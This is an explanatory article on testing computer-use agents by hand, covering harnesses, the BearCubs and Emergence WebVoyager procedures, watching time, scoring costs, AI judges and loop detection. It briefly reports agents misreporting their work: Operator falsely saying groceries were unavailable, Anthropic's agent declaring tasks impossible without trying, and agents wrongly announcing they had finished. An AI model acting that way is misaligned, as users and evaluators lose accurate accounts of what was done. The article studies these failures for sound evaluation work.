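# Time limits and trajectory recording in the manual evaluation of computer-use agents

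## Testing an agent through its web page

Manual evaluation of a computer-use agent means testing it by hand, through the same web page that its customers use. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by reading the screen and sending mouse and keyboard actions. Several of these agents first came out as finished products, so researchers had to test them by pasting in a task and watching. Song, Thai and colleagues (2025) tested four agents this way on 111 questions in *BearCubs*, and named slow evaluation as one of four obstacles to testing web agents properly.

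### How the agent works

The agent runs in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes this loop for Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025. Software adds a screenshot of the browser to the model's context, which is the text and images the model works from. The model writes some reasoning about what to do next, based on the current screenshot and earlier screenshots and actions, and then outputs an action (a click, a scroll or typing). Software carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model returns a result or needs something from the user. Operator, for instance, hands control back to the user for login details and for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

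The model does not control the browser directly. A separate program, usually called the harness, sends screenshots to the model, executes the actions the model requests, returns the results and applies any limits on how long the run may last. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use*, describes the same division of labour for its Claude models.

The harness an agent runs in can change its score by a lot. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in two harnesses on 50 tasks from XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, a benchmark of desktop tasks in which a script checks the result. At the lowest reasoning setting, the model scored 61.8% in a plain harness and 75.6% in Codex, a harness from OpenAI. At the medium setting, it did better in the plain harness, scoring 75.6% there and 67.6% in Codex. After Anthropic fixed a bug in its own harness's zoom tool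 and raised a cap on output length, it found that it had been underreporting an earlier model's OSWorld performance. A score for "an agent" is therefore always a score for a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions.

### A product and an API

API access is a way for a program, with no person at a web page, to start an agent or its model and collect the output. Researchers who have it usually supply their own harness, and with it the browser or desktop in which the agent works. With a product such as Operator, the company runs both. The customer gets a chat box and a view of the agent's screen. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 people using Operator and a rival product called Manus. In Operator the view is a preview inside the chat thread, which the user can enlarge, and the user can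 take over the mouse for a while and then give it back. (The line between the two arrangements has blurred a little: OpenAI now also offers developers a browser that it hosts itself.)

The provider that runs the browser also decides what the agent may do in it. Operator shipped with a blocklist of websites, including many gambling sites. It required the user to supervise actively on sensitive sites such as email, and a second model monitored the screen and could pause the run if something looked suspicious. These protections make sense for customers, but someone testing through the web page measures the model and the protections together. A protection can stall a run for reasons that have little to do with the model's skill.

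Limits also work differently. A researcher with API access writes the limit into the harness. Anthropic's sample code, for example, caps the loop at ten turns by default, with a comment that the cap is there to prevent infinite loops. A tester using a web page has to watch a clock instead.

Testing an agent through its web page also makes it harder to identify the model tested. Song and colleagues used some plain language models as baselines through APIs. One of these, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, has a date in its name, so another researcher can request that exact version for as long as OpenAI serves it. For the computer-use agents, the most precise identification Song and colleagues could give was the date of testing. They ran three of the agents between February 23 and March 1, 2025, and the fourth, ChatGPT Agent, between July 18 and 20. OpenAI has since folded Operator into ChatGPT Agent, as Shome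 and colleagues note, so a researcher who wants to check the Operator result cannot simply retest the same product.

The last difference is that a harness using an API can save every message it sends or receives, while a product shows only the record its maker chose to include. Manus produces a detailed log of actions with links to intermediate states, but Operator's interface shows less.

### Runs, steps and trajectories

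One BearCubs question is about the colour of a circle on Patatap, a website that responds to key presses with sounds and animated shapes. The circle appears when the user presses C while the background is pink. Suppose a researcher gives this question to an agent. The agent loads the site, presses the space bar twice to turn the background pink, presses C, and writes that the circle is probably blue.

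That whole attempt is one **run**, and it is a manual run if a person starts, watches and ends it through the agent's web interface. **Run length** is how long a run lasts. Aggarwal and colleagues measure it from when the agent receives the instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, which leaves out set-up and grading. This convention is reasonable for manual runs too.

A **step** is one action by the agent. The run above has four, if loading the site counts as one. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* allows Claude to return a short sequence of actions in a single response, so a count of responses will be lower than a count of clicks and key presses. Song and colleagues had to rely on what each product showed on the screen. For Anthropic's agent, they counted printed lines beginning with "Tool Use"; for Convergence AI's agent, Proxy, they used the number displayed in the session; and for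 Operator, they copied out the listed steps and counted them. Because these methods differ, a comparison of step counts across the three agents shows little.

The **trajectory** is the ordered record of what the agent saw and did: here, the four actions, the screenshots between them, the final sentence, and the agent's stated reasoning if the product shows it. (Anthropic also uses the word "transcript" for this, and "trial" for a run.)

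With a stored trajectory, a researcher can fix a grading mistake by **rescoring**, which means judging the record again without running the agent. For example, Song and colleagues accept only definite answers, so they would reject "Probably blue" even if blue were right. Someone who finds that rule too strict can apply another rule to the record in a minute or two. **Rerunning** takes more work because it means carrying out the evaluation again with the same agent, tasks and conditions. A rerun is needed to find out whether the agent would get the answer again, since a model's output varies between runs and an agent may fail a task that it passed before.

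In the actual tests, Anthropic's agent gave up on the Patatap question. It reported that the site seemed to load but did not respond to the keyboard.

### BearCubs

Song and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the University of Maryland, built BearCubs to address shortcomings they saw in existing benchmarks. Some ran on simulated websites, which are tidier than real ones. On others, agents were nearing the maximum score. Operator, for example, had already reached 87% on WebVoyager, a popular set of web tasks. Few benchmarks required much beyond reading text and looking at pictures.

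All 111 BearCubs questions need the live web. The researchers wrote 65 of them and trained freelancers to write the rest, accepting 58.2% of their submissions. Each question has a short, unique answer that is available without payment or login and does not appear in Google's result snippets for the question. Fifty-six questions are text-based. One of these asks how a particular encyclopedia of ancient languages transcribes a letter of Lycian, so the agent has to find the book and then the right page. The other 55 are multimodal, meaning that the answer is in a video, a sound, a game, a map or a 3D tour. Shortcuts were hard to rule out for this type. The researchers dropped 13 multimodal questions after text-only agents found the answer some other way, for instance by correctly guessing what a forum comment referred to.

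Each question also comes with a path to the answer, which lists the pages to visit and the important things to do there. At least two authors checked each path. The paths average 6.1 steps and 3.4 web pages, and the longest has 14 steps. These are steps as people wrote them down, and an agent that strays from the path will take more, but the questions are short tasks for someone who knows the path.

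Pages on the live web change, and an answer that once existed only in a video can later appear as text. BearCubs therefore planned to replace questions as they go stale. It also keeps the correct answers private, and researchers have to request them by email through the BearCubs website.

The human baseline comes from people who had not seen the questions before. They could use a browser however they liked and were allowed to give up after 15 minutes. In the results below, "uncertain" covers runs in which the agent abstained or hedged, and "no answer" covers runs in which the agent got stuck and never responded.

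| | Tested in 2025 | All questions | Text-based | Multimodal | Uncertain | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 84.7% | 83.6% | 85.7% | – | 3 (gave up) |
| ChatGPT Agent | July | 65.8% | 76.8% | 54.5% | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI Operator | Feb.–March | 23.4% | 33.9% | 12.7% | 13 | 29 |
| Anthropic Computer Use | Feb.–March | 14.4% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 73 | 0 |
| Convergence Proxy | Feb.–March | 12.6% | 16.1% | 9.1% | 34 | 19 |

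Every agent did worse on the multimodal questions than on the text-based ones, whereas people found the multimodal questions, if anything, easier. The three agents from early 2025 also did worse than OpenAI's Deep Research, a search tool that scored 36.0% even though it cannot operate a screen. The improvement from Operator to ChatGPT Agent took less than five months, but their scores are not quite comparable because ChatGPT Agent had 45 minutes per question and the others had 15.

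These scores are now out of date. On OSWorld-Verified, the July 2025 revision of OSWorld, Aggarwal and colleagues list four 2026 models that score from 78.7% to 86.1%, above the human reference of 72.4%. Harder benchmarks remain, such as OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

### Who ends the run

On a benchmark like OSWorld, software determines when a run ends. Anthropic reports a score of 85.0% for its model Claude Mythos 5 with a maximum of 100 steps per task, and the harness applies the same limit to all 361 tasks in each of five rounds of testing. Readers can see what the limit was, even if they disagree about whether 100 is the right number.

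In a manual run, a person has to decide when to end the session. This is easy when the agent gives an answer or says that it cannot find one. It is harder when the agent is still clicking, because an agent stuck in a loop can look much the same as one that is working slowly through a long table and about to find the right row. Song and colleagues ended a session if the agent fell into a loop without making progress, which someone had to judge each time. The time limit ended any session that had not already stopped.

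A run that ends without an answer counts as a failure. Each of the 111 questions is worth 0.9 percentage points, and the agents near the bottom of the table have very similar scores. Computer Use got 16 questions right and Proxy got 14, but 19 of Proxy's runs ended without an answer. Proxy would have tied Computer Use if more time had led to correct answers in two of those runs, and beaten it with three.

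## Where the evaluator's hours go

Evaluators also spent time on Proxy's 19 unanswered runs, watching each for about 11 minutes on average. This workload affected how Song and colleagues released BearCubs. Keeping the questions private would have meant testing every new agent themselves, and some agents took over 20 minutes per question. So they published the questions without the answers, even though this makes the answers more likely to leak onto the web, and encouraged developers to test their own agents and release the trajectories.

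### The BearCubs procedure

For each run, one of the researchers pasted a question and a standard prompt into the agent's web page, then recorded the screen while the agent worked. Because the agents kept asking for help, Song and colleagues used the prompt to tell them to complete all CAPTCHAs, accept any pop-ups that blocked them, and keep user intervention to a minimum.

If the agent asked for help anyway, the researcher sent one fixed reply: "Please figure out a way to find the answer without user intervention." If it asked again, the researcher ended the session. Sessions also ended when the agent answered or abstained, got stuck in a loop of actions that brought it no closer to the goal, or reached the time limit. The researcher then recorded the answer and the time taken, and saved the trajectory.

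The fixed reply saves time and also keeps testers from adding their own skill to the agent's. A tester who explains a question or solves a CAPTCHA is helping the agent, and some testers will help more than others. However, Operator hands CAPTCHAs to the user by design, so under this rule it can fail a question that it would have answered with a few seconds of help.

The human cost of one task is the sum of four terms:

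> human time = setup + min(run length, time limit) + intervention + scoring

Setup means opening a new session, starting the recorder and pasting in the text. The second term is the time spent watching, and "min" means the shorter of the run's length and the time limit. A three-minute run takes three minutes to watch, and a run that would never end takes the whole limit. Intervention means reading the agent's requests and replying to them. If the clock keeps running while the agent waits for a reply, the watching time already includes that time, so adding it to intervention would count it twice. Scoring means deciding whether the agent succeeded.

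In BearCubs, setup and intervention are short and similar for every question. Intervention can take much longer without a fixed reply. In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, Lee (2025) described asking Operator to put 16 groceries into an online shopping cart. Operator was logged out partway through the second attempt. After Lee logged it back in, it wrongly reported that some items were not available for delivery. Filling the cart took more than 30 minutes and several interventions. Lee ordered the same groceries by hand in less than four minutes.

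### Thirteen hours of Operator

Song and colleagues published the mean time per question for each kind of outcome. The total watching times in the last column below are these means multiplied by the number of runs. The researchers did not report the totals themselves.

| | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain | No answer | Total watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Computer Use | 16 at 2:24 | 22 at 2:35 | 73 at 3:35 | 0 | 5.9 hours |
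| Convergence Proxy | 14 at 1:52 | 44 at 2:41 | 34 at 5:24 | 19 at 11:08 | 9.0 hours |
| OpenAI Operator | 26 at 2:59 | 43 at 3:58 | 13 at 8:06 | 29 at 14:37 | 13.0 hours |
| ChatGPT Agent | 73 at 9:16 | 30 at 16:14 | 3 at 25:55 | 5, no time published | 20.7 hours for 106 runs |

For Operator, the evaluator spent 1.3 hours watching runs with correct answers, 2.8 hours on wrong answers, 1.8 on uncertain ones, and 7.1 on the 29 runs without an answer. Runs without an answer therefore took up about 55% of the viewing time, while runs with correct answers took up only 10%.

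The mean of 14:37 is very close to the limit of 15 minutes. If the researchers applied the limit strictly, at most two of those 29 runs can have ended before the ten-minute mark. They were free to stop a session as soon as they recognised a loop, but with Operator this saved almost no time. (They describe the 14:37 as the time before the agent became trapped, so the sessions may have gone on slightly longer. That would add 11 minutes to the total at most.)

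The people in the human baseline took an average of 4 minutes 46 seconds per question, or 8.8 hours for all 111. Watching Operator took about 50% longer, and Operator answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly.

With a 45-minute limit, Operator's total would have risen from 13.0 hours to about 27.6 if its 29 unanswered runs had each used the full time and still produced no answer. ChatGPT Agent had that limit, and one of its runs lasted 43 minutes 49 seconds and ended in an uncertain answer. Its five runs without an answer could add at most 3.75 hours to the figure in the table, but more than half of its 20.7 hours went to runs that ended in correct answers. A better agent can take longer to test than a worse one, though the evaluator gets more from the time.

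The four agents together needed about 49 hours of watching, which is more than a normal working week. That total excludes setup, scoring and breaks. If setup took two minutes per question, it would add 3.7 hours per agent.

### Scoring a short answer and scoring a whole run

Scoring was a small part of the work in BearCubs. The researchers judged every answer by hand, but they also built an automatic grader from GPT-4o, the language model they had used as a baseline. Given the question and the correct answer, the grader labels each of the agent's answers as correct, wrong, no direct answer, or no answer. It graded all 111 answers in about 90 seconds for about $0.80, while watching Operator produce them took roughly 500 times as long.

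The grader's labels were right 98.2% of the time across five agents, and 98.7% of the time when Song and colleagues reduced the labels to correct and incorrect. With only these two labels, it made two mistakes on Operator's 111 answers. Two mistakes could move a score by up to 1.8 percentage points, which matters when agents score as closely as Proxy and Computer Use, but a person can check the doubtful answers in a few minutes.

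All this depends on the answer being a short string. If the task is to change a setting or make a slide deck, the agent's last message is only its own account of what it did, and someone has to check whether that is true. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 trajectories of up to 100 steps. Three annotators judged each trajectory after reading every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per trajectory. At that rate, 111 tasks would take 87 hours to score, several times as long as it took to watch Operator. Most evaluations could manage with fewer readers, but even one careful reader per run would need many hours.

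AI judges are much cheaper than human evaluators. The most accurate of the 27 models that Sun and colleagues tested cost about $100 for the full set, or ten cents per trajectory. Ten cents is a lot for training an agent, which can take millions of judgments, but for a one-off test accuracy is a bigger problem than price. That model agreed with the human verdict on 89.7% of all trajectories, but on only 69.7% of a subset of 284 hard ones. Seventy per cent of the hard trajectories were failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have done as well on them. Every model's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as a success, so an evaluator who relied on such a judge would tend to report too high a score.

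Even a full record is sometimes not enough to check a verdict. For *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents modify web applications, research engineers checked 300 verdicts from an automatic tester. They had the tester's screenshots and recorded actions, but still had to open the application in 39 cases.

Another option is to write a checking program for each task in advance. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* for 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the web and then produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One program checks that each slide has a citation in its lower left corner. Creating each task and its program took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, so the whole set took roughly 1,000 to 2,000 hours before the main tests began. That much work is reasonable for a benchmark that many people will reuse, but hard to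 justify for a single test of one product.

The programs also needed a list of the pages an agent had visited. Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity, was one of the products Gill and colleagues tested, and it does not return this list. The 189 checks on whether an agent had visited the right pages therefore had to be done by hand.

### Emergence WebVoyager

In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) manually tested Operator on all 535 tasks in their revised version of WebVoyager, almost five times as many tasks as BearCubs has. OpenAI had reported 87% for Operator on the original WebVoyager. Most of the researchers work at Emergence AI, which has built its own web agents. For each run, they recorded a video, the completion time and the final answer.

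The runs lasted from 29 seconds to 1,370 seconds (just under 23 minutes), and the longest went well past the BearCubs limit. Akkil and colleagues chart average times for each website but do not give a total. If the average run had lasted seven minutes, as Operator's did on BearCubs, watching every run would have taken about 62 hours. The tasks are different, so this is only a guide to the scale.

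Two researchers then reviewed each task independently. Written guidelines for each task covered which answer variations to accept and which interactions the agent had to carry out. The reviewers agreed 95.9% of the time, which would leave about 22 tasks in dispute. Having a second reviewer is a good safeguard, but it is time-consuming. Even at two minutes per review, 1,070 reviews take 36 hours.

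Emergence WebVoyager also has rules for when a person may help:

- The evaluator may step in only when a CAPTCHA appears on a website that the task requires.
- The evaluator may retry a task only when the failure clearly had an outside cause, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a temporary outage.
- The agent's own mistakes stand, including system errors and bugs.

Akkil and colleagues take the opposite approach to CAPTCHAs from BearCubs, arguing that it is unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past them on their own. Their rule is better for measuring how well an agent finds its way around websites, because a CAPTCHA doesn't decide the result. But it takes more of the evaluator's time, since someone has to be there to solve the puzzle and watch each retry. The BearCubs rule is closer to what happens when a customer gives the agent a task and leaves it to work alone.

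Operator succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks, ranging from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website. The overall rate is 18 points below OpenAI's, but the two evaluations differed, so the gap does not show that OpenAI made an error. Akkil and colleagues replaced many easy tasks with harder ones and counted a task as failed if the agent completed it on a different website from the one named. OpenAI left out an unstated number of the original tasks.

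Neither Emergence WebVoyager nor BearCubs reports the cost of its labour, but Skyvern's *Web Bench* does. Skyvern, which sells a browser agent, built this benchmark with a company called Halluminate. They ran Operator with a person in the loop and had a person check each result for every agent. The human evaluation cost about $3,000 per agent, which Skyvern gave as the reason for testing only some of the agents on the market.

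### Running several sessions at once

An evaluator could save time by watching several sessions at once. Watching three at a time would cut Operator's 13.0 hours to 4.3 at best. The real saving would be smaller, because two agents may ask for help at the same moment, and a person looking at one window will be slow to notice a loop in another. The BearCubs procedure still suits this arrangement fairly well, because the reply to a request is always the same and an alarm can mark the time limit. An evaluator can also leave some of the judging until later and play the recordings at double speed, which is impossible with a live run.

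Some newer products need less watching. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, an agent in ChatGPT Work can continue after the user closes the computer, and it pauses when it needs a login, a confirmation or more information. An evaluator could therefore start a batch of tasks and come back later. The elapsed time would include any pauses spent waiting for a reply, so the evaluator would need to subtract them or accept that some runs look slower than they were. Someone would still have to stop runs that reach the time limit.

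Quotas restrict how many runs an evaluator can start. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, for a product since withdrawn, lists 40 requests a month on the Plus plan and 400 on Pro. One Plus account would have needed three months for the 111 BearCubs questions. Replies to the agent's questions did not count towards the quota, so the fixed BearCubs reply would not have counted either. OpenAI also limited the number of simultaneous tasks.

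Other quotas run by the day or by the hour. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* gives a limit of 20 tasks a day on one paid plan and 200 on a more expensive one, so BearCubs would take six days on the first and one day on the second. Gemini Agent, a separate Google product, allows 200 requests a day and three tasks at the same time. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a Plus subscriber can send between 5 and 45 messages to that model in five hours. At one message per question, BearCubs would take 3 to 23 of these five-hour periods, and possibly more, since tasks in the cloud can use up the allowance faster. The most expensive ChatGPT plans have no five-hour limit. An evaluator with a research budget can therefore avoid most of the quotas by paying for a more expensive plan, but for a student with an ordinary subscription,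 the length of the test may depend on the quota rather than on the time spent watching the agent.

Confirmation prompts are harder to avoid by paying. By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser needs the user's permission before it visits a new website, and the correct paths through BearCubs include 108 different sites. The user can switch to automatic approval, or allow every site, which OpenAI does not recommend. Actions that are hard to reverse, such as making a payment, need a separate confirmation. With Gemini in Chrome, the user has to review a plan and click a button before each task starts. The user may also have to confirm before Gemini submits a web form, and take over when a site requires someone to accept its terms of service.

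Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three settings for Claude in Chrome, the company's browser extension. In the manual mode, Claude waits for approval before every action. The automatic mode interrupts less but uses more of the plan's allowance, because Claude runs extra checks in the background. In the third mode, Claude does not stop to ask, and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic adds that some websites require approval for every action.

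The BearCubs rule ends a session at the second request for help. If these prompts count as requests for help, an agent on its default settings could fail a question simply because finding the answer required visiting two websites. Anyone repeating the test on a current product would have to change the permission settings first, or treat permission requests differently from requests for help, and report the choice.

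Manual takeover can also fail. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over when the interface had frozen, making takeover impossible. Under the Emergence rules, a bug in the agent counts against it, so it is better for whoever runs the test to decide before the first run whether the takeover window is part of the agent.

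### Consumer agents in 2026

Researchers still test consumer agents through the agents' own interfaces, but they save time on different parts of the work. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran five consumer browser agents through their official interfaces, on tasks that each involve several websites. Some of the researchers work at FellouAI, which makes one of the five agents. *CAP* automated the scoring by having a language model write a checking script for each task, which a judge agent then used to examine the result. The best of the eight systems tested succeeded on 8.0% of tasks, so nearly every run was a failure. Both BearCubs and Emergence WebVoyager found that failed runs take longer, and automatic scoring does not reduce that time.

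*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's AI browser, in agent mode on only eight tasks and repeated each one six times, for 48 runs. Eight tasks cannot show much about what an agent can do in general, but the repeats show whether it gets the same result each time.

BearCubs has 111 varied questions but no repeated runs for any computer-use agent. To see how much scores vary between runs, Song and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1, a language model available to them through an API, four times. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. That figure is a poor guide to how much Operator's scores vary, because Operator has to deal with live pages and pop-ups and can get stuck in loops. Running Operator three more times would have taken another 39 hours of watching.

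## Repetitive loops and how to recognise them

A repetitive loop is a stretch of a run in which the agent repeats actions or page visits without getting closer to the goal. Runs that ended in loops took up more than half of the time evaluators spent watching Operator on BearCubs. An evaluator who recognises a loop early and stops the run can save much of that time, but may also end a run that was about to succeed.

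### Two definitions

The definition above has two parts, repetition and lack of progress. Researchers who count loops usually rely on one or the other.

An exact-repeat definition says that an agent is looping if it takes the same action *k* times while the screen stays the same. *BrowserForge* (2026), an analysis of a small web agent, sets *k* at four: the agent clicks the same spot four or more times and the page does not change. *DeLoop* (2026) needs only one repeat, which can come at any later point in the run. If *a<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's action at step *t* and *o<sub>t</sub>* is what the agent gets back, then step *t* is a repeat when

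> (*a<sub>t</sub>*, *o<sub>t</sub>*) = (*a<sub>i</sub>*, *o<sub>i</sub>*) for some earlier step *i*.

In one of its examples, an agent has to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server but does not mark the result as visited, so the next two searches return the same server and add no information. The same search would not count as a repeat if it returned a different server.

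Some rules ignore the screen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that flags a loop whenever the same action appears twice within a set number of steps. The formula is easy to program, but it would treat scrolling down a page twice as a loop.

A no-progress definition counts any stretch in which the agent gets no nearer to the goal, however varied its actions. This is too broad, because a lot of fruitless work isn't looping. People in the BearCubs human baseline hit an average of 1.5 dead ends per question, where they had to backtrack or restart the search, and one question led to 14. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) distinguishes stalls from "silent semantic drift", in which each action looks sensible but the agent has wandered away from what the user asked for. A drifting agent makes no progress, but it may never repeat an action.

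Here is how three versions of these definitions handle some awkward cases:

| | Same action four times in a row, screen unchanged | Same action and result as any earlier step | No progress towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling down a long list | Not a loop until the list ends | Not a loop until the list ends | Unclear until the right row appears |
| Reloading a page until a result appears on the sixth try | Loop | Loop | Loop, unless the watcher knows a result is coming |
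| Clicking a button that works on the second try | Not a loop | Not a loop | Not a loop |
| Returning to a page to look up something else | Not a loop | Loop | Not a loop |
| Cycling through five different actions that lead nowhere | Not a loop | Loop from the second round | Loop |

Only the five-action cycle is a loop. All three versions can misclassify the reloading case. The *DeLoop* rule detects the cycle, but it also flags the harmless return visit because it doesn't account for why the agent went back.

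Exact matching can also fail on the live web, where a clock or a rotating advert changes a page between visits. The *DeLoop* rule could therefore miss the five-action cycle as well. It could also miss repeated clicks that each land a few pixels further left.

A person watching the run can ignore the advert and, if the product shows the agent's reasoning, read why it went back to a page. A good test is whether the latest round produced anything the previous one did not, such as a new page, piece of text or plan. This is close to the *DeLoop* rule, except that a person decides which differences matter.

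### Why agents loop

Many loops start with an action that has no visible effect. *BrowserForge* attributes its click loops to an agent that misses its target, fails to notice that nothing happened, and clicks again. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, studied agents small enough to run on local hardware and found one that kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty. When they sampled other actions from the same model at the same point, one of them would have ended the loop by typing the web address directly.

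An agent can also misread the screen because its screenshot is out of date. The OSWorld 2.0 paper describes agents acting on an interface that has changed since their last screenshot. The opposite problem is a screenshot taken too early. Aggarwal and colleagues built a fast version of their harness that returns a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, compared with the usual two to three seconds. When GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window in this harness, the window was missing from the first screenshot. It appeared in the second, which the agent requested 5.8 seconds later without acting in between. An agent that did not request a second screenshot might have concluded that the command had failed and repeated it.

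Earlier failures can also drop out of the agent's context. In their main experiments, Lee and Choi gave each agent its four most recent screenshots, so an agent cycling through five pages would no longer have a screenshot of the first page when it returned there. Song and colleagues saw agents return to pages where they had already failed to find the answer. More memory does not necessarily fix this. When Lee and Choi gave the agents a longer history or more steps, fewer runs ran out of steps, but more ended with the agent wrongly announcing that it had finished.

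Finally, the agent may have no rule for giving up. In *WebSuite*, Li and Waldo (2024) added time limits of 90 or 300 seconds after finding that early web agents sometimes clicked a single element dozens of times. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scanner that checks agents' software for the same problem by searching for paths that can repeat costly operations indefinitely. The scanner accepts a limit as effective only if it applies to the repeated path itself. For example, a cap on clicks per page visit would not stop an agent that keeps moving between two pages.

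Agents can also fail by giving up too easily. Anthropic's Computer Use never got permanently stuck on BearCubs, but it ended most of its runs without a definite answer and sometimes declared a task impossible without trying it.

Telling an agent that it is looping may not help much. Lee and Choi gave one small model a written warning, with advice to change its approach, whenever it seemed stuck. It repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases and went on to fail in 92.8%.

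### Low reasoning effort

Aggarwal and colleagues found a case in which less reasoning led to longer runs. They ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 50 OSWorld tasks, using the same harness but different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Steps per task | Time per task | Tokens generated per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
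| Low | 33.6% | 56.0 | 492 seconds | 1,598 |
| Medium | 57.6% | 32.5 | 268 seconds | 4,125 |

At medium effort, the model generated more than twice as much text but finished in little more than half the time. Each step took between eight and nine seconds at either setting, so nearly all of the time saved came from taking fewer steps.

Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the extra steps to poor choices of action, including repeating actions that had already failed. In some low-effort runs, for instance, the model kept trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations instead of typing it. The researchers based this explanation on reading the trajectories and did not publish a count of repeated actions, so it is unclear how many of the 23.5 extra steps were loops rather than other mistakes.

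The effect also doesn't hold for every model. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on the same tasks at both low and medium effort, but medium effort roughly doubled its time, from 127 to 250 seconds. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared effort settings for several older models on tasks ranging from web browsing to coding, and higher effort reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons. Anyone testing an agent by hand should record the reasoning setting if the product shows one, because it can change both the score and the time spent watching.

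### Loops labelled by people and by AI judges

Song and colleagues set no number of repeats or minimum duration for a "dead loop" in BearCubs, so the person watching had to judge when the agent was in one. The counts of runs without an answer exclude runs in which the agent looped for a while and then answered, so they understate how often the agents looped. Song and colleagues did not report whether two watchers would have stopped the same runs.

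In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), six experts labelled trajectories after the runs had finished, by reviewing the screenshots, actions and reasoning. The 1,302 trajectories came from agents built on four language models and covered 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. For each trajectory, an expert answered whether the agent had looped "through a sequence of actions that did not make progress towards the goal". The experts discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed on a label.

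Lù and colleagues did not publish an overall rate of looping, but their detailed results imply that experts found loops in 584 of the 1,106 trajectories in the main test set, or 53%. The rate was about 34% on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in workplace software, and about 78% on WorkArena++, where each task combines several smaller ones. These agents date from early 2025. A second expert checked only the success labels, on part of the data, and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. Agreement about loops may be lower, since it depends on what each expert considers progress.

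The researchers then asked AI judges the same question. GPT-4o found 96.9% of the trajectories that the experts had labelled as loops. The experts agreed with 80.4% of its loop labels. This means it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the trajectories without loops. Even so, GPT-4o was better at recognising loops than success. When it said that an agent had succeeded, the experts agreed only about 70% of the time.

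A cheaper judge, GPT-4o mini, detected only 18.5% of the loops when it received the final screenshot along with the list of actions and reasoning, compared with 59.1% without the screenshot. A loop is a pattern across many steps, and the screenshot seems to have distracted the model from it.

An AI judge like this could sort finished runs for a person to check. It would be less useful for deciding when to stop a run, because the experts labelled whole trajectories and did not mark where loops began.

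### An automatic detector

Lee and Choi published a detector that works while the agent is running. It has five rules for spotting repetition and asks the agent's own model for a second opinion:

1. The agent proposes an action. Before carrying it out, the harness notes the type of action, any typed text or keys, and the place on the screen.
2. The detector compares the proposal with the last five actions. It raises an alarm if this would be the third click in roughly the same place, the third scroll or wait, or the third time the agent has typed the same text or pressed the same keys. It also raises one if the model's last two responses were identical and it is continuing with the same type of action, or if the recent actions form a repeating cycle of two, three or four.
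3. After an alarm, the harness asks the model whether it is stuck. The model gets the task, the current screenshot and the recent steps, but not the reason for the alarm, so that the reason does not sway its answer.
4. If the model confirms the loop, the harness samples four alternative actions, removes any that would continue the loop, and picks from the rest. If none is left, the original action goes ahead.

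This detector redirects the agent instead of ending the run. An evaluator with API access could use the first three steps as a stopping rule, but the results show how often it would be wrong.

Some of the mistakes are false alarms. The rules do not check whether the screen has changed, so the third scroll down a long list sets off an alarm, as does the third reload of a page still loading. The model then has to recognise that the repetition is reasonable. Lee and Choi also tried raising the alarm at the second repeat. This cut the success rate of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 34.8% to 33.0%, almost back to the 32.8% it had scored with no detector.

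The detector also misses some loops, such as a cycle of five clicks in different parts of the screen. Its cycle check covers only nine actions, including the proposed one, and two rounds of a five-action cycle take ten. Lee and Choi acknowledge that longer or irregular cycles can go undetected.

In one set of results, the recovery procedure started on 192 tasks, and the agent then completed 34 of them. A rule that ended each run at the first confirmed loop would have turned those 34 successes, or 18% of the runs it stopped, into failures. This comparison is slightly biased against the rule, because in 26 of the 34 runs the detector had changed at least one action and may have rescued the run. In the other eight, the agent succeeded without any changes from the detector.

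For a simpler rule, *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests either a maximum number of steps, such as 50, or a special procedure for when nothing has changed in *k* steps. Like a time limit, a maximum number of steps eventually ends every long loop, but it also ends any long run that was going well.

### Looping in 2026

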